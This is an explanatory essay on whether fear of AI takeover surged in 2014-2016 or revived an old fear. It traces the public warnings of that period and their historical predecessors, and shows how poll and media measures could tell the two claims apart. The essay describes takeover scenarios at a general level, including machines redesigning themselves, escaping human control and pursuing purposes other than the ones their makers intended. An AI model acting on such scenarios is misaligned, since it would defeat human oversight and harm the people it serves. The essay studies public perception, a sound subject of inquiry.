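# Did fear of AI takeover surge in the mid-2010s, or was it an old fear returning?

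## The alarm of 2014 to 2016 and the question it raises

Takeover fear is the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will escape human control and then rule, replace or destroy humanity. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have explored the idea for at least a century. Between 2014 and 2016, several famous people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, said publicly that they took it seriously, and journalists began to report a surge of fear. Other commentators thought an old fear was returning. Whether these two claims conflict depends on what rose, from what starting point, and whether it later fell. Commentators at the time seldom gave figures for any of this.

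### The events in order

The run of warnings began with an article in the British newspaper *The Independent*, dated to 1 May 2014 in Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023). Stephen Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Prompted by the new Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*, they argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". They based this on an idea they credited to Irving Good in 1965, that machines cleverer than people could keep improving their own design. They wrote that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

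Two months later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument at length in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published on 3 July 2014 according to the EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)*. The Oxford Martin School (2014), in its summary for the release, defined a superintelligence as a machine mind that surpasses general human intelligence. Bostrom's central comparison is with animals. The fate of many species now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves, and our fate would depend in the same way on what the machine did, though we have the one advantage of making the first move.

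Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter over the weekend of 2 and 3 August, a month before its American release. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced his two messages. In the first he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in the second he hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. The Christian Science Monitor reported that users shared or favourited the first message thousands of times.

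On 24 October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an audience member asked Musk about AI. He called it "our biggest existential threat" and used a phrase that became famous, "summoning the demon", which Kedmey (2014) quoted in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Silicon Republic printed a fuller quotation, in which Musk prefaced the remark about the threat with "If I had to guess" and added that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. Later reports tended to quote the threat without mentioning that it was a guess.

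Hawking's best-known sentence also had a modest origin, a BBC question about the new software that helped him to speak, which used a basic form of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2 December 2014) reports his reply that the primitive forms developed so far had proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

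By the end of the year, writers were commenting on the alarm itself. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) opened by observing that Musk, Hawking and Bostrom "have the media buzzing". Scoblete (2014), a technology editor writing for CNN, thought that people who had worried about killer machines for years and been dismissed as crackpots were now in good company. "In the academic community at least," he added, "AI anxiety is booming." These remarks are about the media and academics, and neither writer offered evidence about the general public.

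The open letter that followed was much quieter in its wording. The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with risks to humanity's survival, released it after holding a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. The institute's website now dates the letter 28 October 2015, but Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it there on 11 January. A Cambridge research centre announced it the same day in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which counted just over 70 signatories among AI scientists and safety researchers. Thousands more signed later. The text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction or machines taking over. It recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial", mentions "potential pitfalls", and comes closest to the subject of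 control with the line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Yet CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* presented it as a letter about AI "developing beyond human control". On 15 January Musk announced a $10 million gift for the research the letter recommended (Stop Killer Robots, 2015).

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sided with Musk in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Sophos' *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers* (2015) quoted the session that February. In the summer Hawking and more than a thousand scientists signed a second open letter, this time against autonomous weapons. In December Musk and others announced OpenAI, a $1 billion research project that they presented partly as a response to their own worries.

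The last event in the usual list was the Go match between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol of South Korea, which AlphaGo won by four games to one between 9 and 15 March 2016. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called Lee the best player of the past decade. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* repeated a *New Scientist* report of national shock, with a Korean headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent's remark that "many people drank alcohol". Gizmodo drew on the same report for its account of Korean fears, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* described "soaring public attention" and an industrial strategy that the government hurried out in response. Since the government responded to the alarm with a plan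 to build more AI, the public probably did not mainly fear being ruled by it, though this is an inference.

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos assembled a chronology of warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos argues that prestigious people from other fields shaped the picture of AI as an existential threat, and that their knowledge of AI "remains questionable". That fits Musk and Hawking, but not Russell. Leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also signed the letter of January 2015, but its text was mild, and the phrases that made headlines came mostly from outsiders.

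### Takeover fear and its neighbours

People worry about AI for several reasons, and headlines and polls often combine them. For example, the BBC's report on Hawking has a headline about the end of mankind, but it also covers the loss of millions of jobs and the difficulty of fighting terrorists online without giving up privacy.

The *Independent* article was more careful. It put autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term, and machines that outwit their makers after that. In the short run, according to the article, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long run on "whether it can be controlled at all". Takeover fear can be identified by the same distinction, since it begins where no human is in charge any more. An employer who replaces clerks with software is still in charge of it. So is a general whose weapon picks its own targets, at least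 while it works as intended, and a company or state whose system reads people's messages. Gates made the same distinction in his Reddit answer. He expected that machines would first do many jobs, which should be good if people managed it well, and that they would become intelligent enough to be a concern only some decades later.

"Take over" can refer to a job or to the world. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) reported a British poll from the month of the Go match in which 60% feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. Anyone who quotes the larger number as fear of "AI taking over" the world overstates that fear by about two-thirds. Specialists also make mistakes about what people were warning against and when. Nerlich's survey of the British press says that 2015 "began" with the letter against autonomous weapons, but the newspaper article it quotes dates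 from August, and the letter that appeared in January was a mild one about research.

### What a surge would look like in numbers

Suppose a pollster asks people every year, in the same words, whether they worry about an AI takeover. Only repeated questions, which pollsters ask in identical words on two or more dates, allow a fair comparison. The table shows four invented sets of answers, in per cent.

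| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat baseline | 20 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Spike | 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 35 | 28 | 22 | 20 |
| Step change | 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 35 |
| Steady trend | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |

The baseline is the usual level before the period in question, here about 20% in the first three rows. The flat series has only small variations, which sampling alone would produce. If the true figure is 20%, a random sample of 1,000 people will usually give a figure between 17.5% and 22.5%. A spike is a rise followed by a fall back towards the earlier level. A step change is a rise to a new level that then holds. In a steady trend, worry grows by a similar amount each year, including 2014.

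If the pollster had asked only in 2012, 2014 and 2015, the answers would have been 20%, 30% and 35% in the spike, the step change and the steady trend. Figures from before 2012 would show the steady trend, because in that case worry was already climbing, but only figures from after 2015 can separate the spike from the step change. A commentator with good yearly data at the end of 2014 could have told a steady trend from a sudden rise, but not whether a sudden rise would last. A pollster who first asked in 2015 would get 35%, which may be alarming but isn't evidence of a rise without an earlier figure to compare it with.

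Longer series could also show that fear comes in waves, in which case the latest rise would be both a surge and part of an old pattern. Suppose worry stood at 30% in 1965, 15% in 1975, 32% in 1985, 14% in 1995, 15% in 2005 and 33% in 2015. Worry would have more than doubled between 2005 and 2015, but only to one point above its 1985 level. The two descriptions conflict only if "surge" means that nothing like it had ever happened, or if "old pattern" means that fear had stayed at the same level all along. If each wave peaked higher than the one before, part of the latest rise would be new.

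Some writers in 2014 already described the alarm as both a surge and the return of an old fear. For Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, the dark view of AI was "never far from the surface" and had "returned to the headlines". The computer scientist David Dowe wrote in The Conversation that Hawking had "revived" a debate, and quoted a warning from 1967 to show how old it was. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, describes earlier periods of hype about AI in 1960–1975 and 1980–1990, and says that the term gained momentum in the mass media in 2015 and 2016. These dates are evidence of waves of interest in AI. Fear may or may not have risen with them, since hype includes hope as well as dread.

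### Attention, share and level of worry

"Fear rose" can refer to at least three quantities. Attention is how much people discuss a subject, whatever they say about it. Share is the proportion of AI coverage, or of films or stories, that expresses fear of an AI takeover. Level of worry is the proportion of survey respondents who say they are worried.

A newspaper might print 100 articles on AI in 2010, 20 of them voicing fear of a takeover, and 1,000 in 2016, 100 of them fearful (these numbers are also invented). Its coverage of AI would have grown tenfold and the number of fearful articles fivefold, while the fearful share would have halved, from 20% to 10%. A reader who remembers the paper as calmer in 2010 and an editor who says its coverage has become less fearful would both be right, because the reader is going by the number of fearful articles and the editor by their share. The archive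 contains no information about how worried readers were.

The three diverge for ordinary reasons. New products and company news lead to articles unrelated to fear, which raises attention but lowers the share of articles that are fearful. An editor can raise that share by giving a mild document a frightening introduction, as happened with the letter of January 2015. People also don't automatically believe what they read. Some of the thousands who passed on Musk's message about nukes presumably did so to laugh at it, while other people may have worried for years without being asked by a pollster.

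News archives are the record to use for measuring how much attention the fear of AI takeover received. They can also show what share of AI articles expressed it, if somebody reads and sorts them. A keyword count alone is not enough. Nerlich searched a news database for "existential risk" together with AI and found over 2,000 articles in English since 2005, with a marked upturn from about 2017, later than every event described above. That search measures attention to only one phrase, so it includes articles that ridicule the idea and misses those that predict a robot uprising in plainer words. It also can't show a share without the total number of AI articles.

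Of the three records, only surveys measure the level of worry, and they show change only where pollsters repeated a question. For fiction, we can count films and stories and calculate the share in which machines rebel, but those figures reflect what writers chose to write and what studios and publishers thought would sell, often years before release. *Transcendence* was already in cinemas when Hawking and his co-authors used it to introduce their warning, so its makers cannot have been responding to the alarm of 2014.

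## The case that something new happened

People who thought something new was happening in 2014 and 2015 made two claims, either of which could be true without the other. Some believed the public had become more afraid of machines. Others thought the fear was familiar, but that eminent scientists and technologists were now saying what film-makers and supposed cranks had said for years.

### The claim that public fear rose

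Sherman (2015) suggested in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, a March article in the business magazine *Fortune*, that people's dread of intelligent machines had perhaps reached "an all-time high since B movies of the 1950s". The phrase is hard to interpret because "all-time high" means that the dread had never been greater, while "since" implies that it had been at least as great in the 1950s. Sherman probably meant the second, with less fear in the decades between. If so, the claim fits well with the idea of an old fear returning.

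Sherman based this claim on people's worry about their jobs, including white-collar ones, and on the warnings from Gates, Hawking and Musk. Worry about jobs is different from fear of a takeover, and the views of three famous men don't show what the public thought. Sherman cited no polls or counts of any kind. Most of the article quotes five experts who thought the worry was overblown. One of them, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, considered it unrealistic to predict computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us".

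Ian Sample, science editor of the British newspaper *The Guardian*, made a narrower claim about attention that June. He wrote that "apocalyptic pronouncements from scientists and entrepreneurs" had driven a surge in interest in AI, a sentence that Truthdig's *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?* reprinted. (Hot Air's *Will the machines ever rise up?* (2015) carried an extract on 27 June.) A new television drama about robots, *Humans*, prompted the article, and much of it played the danger down. Nigel Shadbolt, a professor of AI at Southampton University, told Sample that the real danger was "natural stupidity".

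Sherman and Sample were both reporting impressions. Journalists are well placed to notice what other journalists are writing about, but they have no special insight into what readers feel. Their remarks are decent evidence that the press was paying more attention to AI in 2015, but only weak evidence that the public was more afraid.

### The claim that the speakers changed

Scoblete, the technology editor who wrote for CNN in December 2014, described something different, a change in what people could say about AI in public without inviting ridicule. People who worried about robots ending the human race, he wrote, used to be put in the same category as those "who see Elvis lurking in their waffles". Then Hawking and Musk voiced the same worry, and philosophers, physicists and computer scientists joined them. That change could have happened without anybody else becoming more afraid.

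Two leading AI researchers agreed that new voices had arrived, but were less impressed by them. Tom Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was a former president. They had published a statement, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2015. That October, in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) wrote that discussions of AI had "jumped into the public eye over the past year" and that the prominent people who feared for humanity's survival came "mostly from outside of computer science".

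They themselves thought the risk of losing control of AI was "very small and far in the future". They particularly doubted that a machine could set off an explosion of intelligence by repeatedly redesigning itself. Computational complexity, the number of steps needed to solve a problem, limits what any algorithm can do, and they thought such a runaway process ran counter to those limits. They wanted researchers to study the possibility, but asked for more effort on nearer problems, such as software bugs, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions too literally, and clumsy handovers between people and machines.

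So Scoblete was right about celebrities and only partly right about experts. His claim also depends on a contrast with the past, when supposedly only crackpots worried about AI takeover.

### Respected people who warned earlier

On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast a talk by Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, which *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes at length. Turing said that if machines came to think better than people, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", even if we could keep them subservient by cutting the power at the right moments. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another radio talk from about the same time, he said he expected the machines to "take control" at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical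 novel of 1872.

Gonçalves reads these talks as satire of intellectuals who feared for their own standing. On this reading, Turing sincerely believed that machines could humble them, and he rather looked forward to it. If that is right, Turing is a poor example of a frightened expert. He was also much less famous in 1951 than Hawking was in 2014. The Royal Society had just elected him a fellow, but much of his wartime work was secret, and he became widely known only long after his death.

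Norbert Wiener was plainly in earnest. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had popularised the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He first gave his warning in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959, then published it in the journal *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He described a program that played checkers (draughts) and adjusted its strategy by studying its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it, who therefore no longer fully controlled it or understood how it reached its moves. Such machines also work much faster than people, who may not see what has gone wrong until it is too late to intervene. A bottle factory instructed to maximise production could bankrupt its owner with bottles no one would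 buy. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". He compared the problem to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Dietterich and Horvitz also used 55 years later, and wrote that Butler's catastrophe, the dominance of the machine, "comes nearer and nearer".

Wiener also thought the "man in the street" assumed that a machine could do only what people had put into it, and that many people had therefore "pooh-poohed" the danger. He made this remark at the end of the decade when Sherman supposed that fear had last been so high. Like Sherman's, Wiener's remark is only an impression, but he was describing his own time.

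The statistician Irving Good, whom Hawking and his co-authors credited with the idea of self-improving machines, is a less straightforward case because he saw the danger but still recommended building such a machine soon. Writers often quote his remark in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far cleverer than any person would be the last invention people need ever make. Gizmodo pointed out that they usually drop the condition that follows, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and Scoblete dropped it too. They also tend to leave out Good's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

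In the 1990s the most prominent Briton warning of AI takeover was Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that people would lose control as they gave more intelligence to networks they depended on too much to switch off, and told readers to prepare for "a life of slavery, with human farms". Salon (1999) called him the futurist British news was most likely to quote, and Andrew (1999), in the book review *In the Mind of the Machine*, mentioned heavy publicity in the press and on BBC television and radio.

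When the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures for young people in 2000, some scientists were appalled and, according to Times Higher Education, called him a "buffoon". Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, wrote on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest AI society that Warwick was no spokesman for the subject and that most AI researchers did not share his predictions. Warwick had a university chair, airtime and one of the best-known platforms in British science, yet many of his peers treated him as a crank. This supports Scoblete's account of how the worriers used to be treated.

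Bill Joy is the hardest case for that account. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had co-chaired the US president's advisory committee on information technology. In April 2000 the technology magazine *Wired* published his long article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. Joy saw a common feature in all three, which was that their products could copy themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". His discussion of robots relied heavily on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared humanity's prospects with those of South America's marsupials, which northern mammals largely wiped out once a land bridge joined the continents.

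Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing organisation, reported that Joy's article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed him about it. Within weeks, Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers connected with Xerox, replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They thought that worries about robots were premature, because robots could hardly learn and had no social life. But they also wrote that everyone needed to listen to Joy, and that the turn from cheering to warning in a magazine like *Wired* marked "an important and surprising moment in the digital zeitgeist". So by 2000 commentators were already describing an alarm from a respected technologist as something new.

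Joy's alarm differed from the alarm of 2014 because robots were only one of the three dangers he named, and because he was one person, whereas several people spoke out within a few months in 2014. Like Wiener, he also thought other people were too calm. He asked why they weren't more concerned about such nightmares. When he asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about humans merging with robots, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

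A weaker form of Scoblete's claim holds. Respected people had given the warning before, at least twice in complete seriousness and to large audiences. The 2014 warnings were new in that several respected people gave them at once, and two of those people were among the most famous in the world.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

AI researchers had also studied the matter as a group. In 2008 Horvitz, as president of the AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its published terms of reference included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and cited Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and popular films. The 25 listed members included Dietterich, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

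*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report by the panel's two chairs, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Members of the group that studied the question suggested explaining to the public how unlikely these outcomes were. They also wanted more research on checking how complex systems would behave. The panel was therefore not an early warning, although people often list it as one. It does show that leading researchers thought the worry deserved months of discussion five years before Hawking's article.

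Some panelists also believed in 2009 that concern was growing among the general population, and pointed to a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity Is Near*. If they were right, worry was already rising before 2014, which would suggest a trend rather than a sudden surge. But these impressions (a complacent public in 1959, calm friends around 2000, growing concern in 2009, a high in 2015) do not reliably show a steady rise, because Wiener and Joy wanted to warn people and so were likely to see them as complacent, while the panelists wanted to reassure people and so were likely to see them as anxious.

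The best testimony that experts changed their minds comes from the panel's other chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute, he recalled that in 2008 and 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Five years later he saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed it mainly to machine perception, which had finally begun to work after more than fifty years, so that systems could start to see and hear. He also mentioned commercial investment on a scale new to the field and the success of neural networks, which needed far more data and computing power than researchers had in the 1980s.

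Selman had helped to run the sceptical panel, which gave him a basis for comparison that Sherman and Scoblete lacked. But his phrase "a good fraction" was imprecise, and he acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus on what to do. Horvitz's view had hardly changed. Sherman's article quoted him as saying of people losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

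### Institutes, money and a letter

Those who think 2014 was different can reply that the earlier warnings were isolated. Wiener and Joy published theirs, other people responded, and the discussion ended. But between 2014 and 2016, the concern gained institutes, research money and a letter with thousands of signatures.

The institutes are the weakest part of this reply, because some of them were older than the alarm. Scoblete listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among "several new institutions", but Oxford had set it up in 2005, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute did begin in 2014, as did Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study, which was planned to report on AI and society every five years. But in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz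 (2014) traced the study's roots to the AAAI panel and said that he had proposed it early that year, which was probably before the first headlines. He suggested eighteen topics for the study, including loss of control, which he said people had worried about "for over a hundred years".

The AAAI panelists had recommended research in 2009, but the funding offered for it in 2015 was new. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that on 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced grants of about $7 million to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Most of the money came from Musk's $10 million gift. The remaining $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, whose staff described the competition as the first formal call for proposals in the field and the first to seek out mainstream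 academics. The £1 million that Oxford and Cambridge received came from the same programme and is not additional funding.

Even so, the grants are an imperfect measure of takeover fear. Some went to projects on the economic effects of AI, on human control of weapons, and on getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Researchers apply for grants for many reasons, so the nearly 300 applications don't show how many applicants feared a takeover. The winners included Dietterich, who thought the danger remote, and Manuela Veloso, another member of the 2009 panel. Practically all the money came from two sources, so one rich man's decision accounts for most of the jump.

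According to Kumar, Musk made that decision after seeing how many AI researchers had signed the open letter of January 2015. The letter was new in that no earlier warning had anything like its list of names. But its text was mild and named the AAAI panel as a forerunner. Its organisers also wanted to avoid film imagery. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, objected to the *Terminator* scenario because it "distracts from the real issues", and was not worried that it would come true.

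The reply therefore holds for organisation and funding. Before 2014, a researcher who took the problem seriously had a few essays to read and almost nowhere to apply for money, and by the middle of 2015 that had changed. The reply holds less well for the ideas, which people had been passing on for decades. Turing and Wiener both took theirs partly from Butler, and the AAAI panelists discussed Good's. The reply also doesn't support the claim that the public became more afraid, because a few hundred researchers and two donors can build a field without much change in how everyone else feels.

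### What each claim predicts

Surveys offer the clearest test. If public fear rose, more people should have said they were worried about an AI takeover in 2015 or 2016 than in earlier surveys that asked the same question. If Sherman's comparison was also right, surveys from the 1950s should show a similar level of worry, with lower levels in between. If the only change was in who voiced the fear, the public's answers should have stayed near their baseline while AI researchers' answers changed.

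The timing of any rise in fear also matters, because Hawking and Musk cannot have caused one that was already under way before May 2014. A later rise would be consistent with both claims, since the famous speakers could have persuaded the public. Fear would then have followed their pronouncements, as interest did in Sample's account.

News coverage of takeover fear should have risen under either claim, so counting articles cannot show which is right. The fearful share of AI coverage and the people reporters quoted are more informative. If the public was more frightened, that share should have grown even in articles that did not mention any of the famous warnings. If only the speakers changed, the growth should be concentrated in articles that quote the new speakers, and earlier articles should contain much the same fear from less eminent people. In that case, there should also be smaller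 rises around 1997 and 2000, when Warwick and Joy gave their warnings. The closer those rises come to the 2014 level, the less new the later alarm was.

Fiction would respond more slowly. If audiences had become more afraid, and studios and publishers thought this fear would sell, the share of stories in which machines rebel should have begun to rise some years after 2014. If the only change was in who voiced the fear, the share could have stayed the same, although writers might have borrowed Bostrom's vocabulary for their machines. A flat share would not rule out a rise in fear, because frightened people may avoid such stories.

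## The case that an old fear had returned

In June 2015 the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that "history is repeating itself" in the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates (*Mocking AI Panic*, Proudfoot, 2015). She wrote that newspapers had printed much the same predictions about room-sized computers in the 1940s, and that Turing had made fun of them. The main difference she saw was that alarm now "spreads further and more quickly", since Musk could reach 1.7 million Twitter followers with one message.

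Other writers said similar things, both then and later. Most of them ran together two claims that lead to different predictions about 2014.

### A constant undertone or a series of waves

If people have a constant background fear of machines, surveys should show it at about the same level from 2005 to 2015, with no change around 2014. Only the amount of talk about it would have risen. If the fear comes in waves, it should have risen between 2014 and 2016 and fallen afterwards, with similar rises and falls at earlier dates.

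Some writers describe the fear as both constant and changing. In *The machines are taking over*, a post on his blog Rough Type, the technology writer Nicholas Carr wrote that our fears about computers "remain remarkably consistent" while "cycling through peaks and valleys in some as yet undiagnosed pattern". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) similarly says that fear-mongering always loses its edge over time, but "it never stops". Both descriptions can be true if the content of the fear stays the same while its level rises and falls. But then the constancy of its content doesn't help us decide whether the fear rose in a given year.

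The anthropologist Genevieve Bell, who worked for the chipmaker Intel, comes closest to the view that the fear is constant. Experientia's *Technology and moral panic* summarises a 2011 interview in which she called panic over new technology one of the constants of our culture. She suggested that a technology sets off a panic if it changes people's relationship to time, to space and to one another, and that it has to change all three. Electricity caused a panic, while the fountain pen did not. In a passage that pbahra posted to the website Slashdot as *Technology and Moral Panic*, she said that such panic is "remarkably stable" and always centres on women and children. When electric light came to American homes, for example, people worried that predators would be able to tell who was in. Bell also thought that panics were becoming more frequent because innovation was speeding up, so the number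 of panics could grow even though the tendency to panic stayed constant.

Takeover fear fits this theory badly. No superintelligent machine existed in 2014, so none had changed anyone's relationship to time, space or other people, and the warnings concerned everybody, not women and children in particular. Bell seems to have treated it as a separate case. In *Genevieve Bell*, an interview published in *The Observer* in November 2016 (Tucker, 2016), she described a "Frankenstein anxiety" that she said was not why people had worried about cars or electricity. It concerns attempts to bring something to life, and she found it in the Jewish legend of the golem and in *The Terminator*. (The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex".) In a talk to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers who work in industry, she traced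 the fear back to lifelike automata such as Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck. She did not think it was universal, and said that Japanese culture had a much more hopeful idea of robots. She also did not think it was mainly a fear of death, and said that the machines in the recent films *Her* and *Ex Machina* abandon people rather than kill them.

One of Bell's remarks would explain how fear could be constant overall and still surge around AI. Fear "has always been there", she said in Splinter's *Why we fear technology*, but at particular moments "it leaps from one domain to another". If she is right and people's worry moved to AI from something else around 2014, polls about AI would have shown a steep rise, while polls about technology in general would have shown no change.

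Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the most explicit version of the wave claim. His colleagues had developed it to describe fears about privacy in ITIF's *Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), and Atkinson (2018) applied it to AI in *Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a California state commission. On this account, fear of a new technology follows a bell curve. At first people trust the technology, or at least don't mind it. Then critics attract attention, and journalists, politicians, regulators and researchers repeat their claims because each group benefits from doing so. Fear rises to a "Height of Hysteria", then falls as people use the technology and learn what it can and can't do. Eventually the public moves on to panic about the next invention, and ITIF says the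 cycle repeats because "memories fade".

In *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* (Atkinson, 2016), Atkinson complained that the public "has become so technophobic" that people were taking science-fiction claims seriously, so he did not deny that fear had risen. But only one of the report's five myths is about takeover, and the others are about jobs, stupidity, privacy and bias. ITIF, which published the report, also exists to promote innovation, so it has an interest in arguing that fears of technology always pass.

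In 2020, the psychologist Amy Orben described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", after the king in Greek myth who must roll the same boulder uphill for ever, and blamed it partly on her own profession. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes a passage in which she says that psychologists play an increasingly prominent role in these cycles and should ask whether they do any good. Orben was writing about how digital technology affects its users, so her account supports only by analogy the claim that fear of AI takeover comes in waves.

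One weak point in the analogy is its explanation for the fall in fear, which is that people stop being afraid of a technology once they know it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* gives the example of Socrates, who thought that writing would make learners forgetful, a complaint hardly anyone now makes about books. People can learn from experience that books haven't ruined their memories, but they can't learn from using today's computers whether a far more capable one would obey them. Takeover fear could still fade because people lose interest or progress in AI stalls, but then it should revive whenever machines do something new and impressive, so it might never die out the way worry about electric light did.

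### Electronic brains in 1946

Proudfoot's comparison begins with the first electronic computers. The US Army and the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia presented one of them, ENIAC, to the press on 14 February 1946. Reporters watched it add 5,000 numbers in a second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have been in the air for 30 seconds.

For *ENIAC* (1995), Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University, collected 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and analysed the words writers used to describe the machine, mainly in headlines. They called it a brain, a robot and a "Mechanical Einstein", and described it as fast, intelligent and infallible.

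The mood of these headlines is awe. Martin lists 36 of them, and not one warns that machines might rule or destroy people. The closest is the phrase "a mathematical Frankenstein" in the text of a *Los Alamos Times* article, but the writer was praising ENIAC for its speed and for making no mistakes. Some of the coverage hints slightly at other worries. One Philadelphia paper announced that the machine did the work of 20,000 people, and a headline the next year reported a Briton's claim that a new robot brain "Makes Ours Act Like Moron", which at most hurts human pride. Martin believes that such language raised expectations "and even fear", and that photographs of small figures tending a room full of wires resembled scenes from the film *Metropolis*. But she mainly describes how inflated hopes led to disappointment and distrust.

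Proudfoot's quotations are much darker. She wrote that newspapers announced that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) draws on the same quotations and adds others. Some are about extinction, with humans as the "victims of their own brain products". Others are about jobs (the machines would make many essential people redundant) or status (those still in work would be "moronic button-pushers"). When the National Physical Laboratory in London displayed a trial version of Turing's computer, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Musk made a similar comparison in 2014.

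Takeover fear was certainly in print, in strikingly similar words, but it is unclear how common it was. Proudfoot dates the fearful reaction to the mid-1940s and Oxford University Press to the late 1940s and early 1950s, and neither names the newspapers or counts the articles. Both were looking for alarm, whereas Martin used whatever her collection contained and found almost no fear of takeover in it. Her sample has its own bias, since the clippings came from the papers of two computer pioneers, John Mauchly and John Atanasoff, who may have kept the flattering ones. It is also mostly about a single event in February 1946, while some of the frightening lines probably came after a speech that October, in which Viscount Mountbatten spoke of machines that would have memory, exercise judgement and play chess. People may have found the idea of such machines more frightening than a machine that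 did arithmetic.

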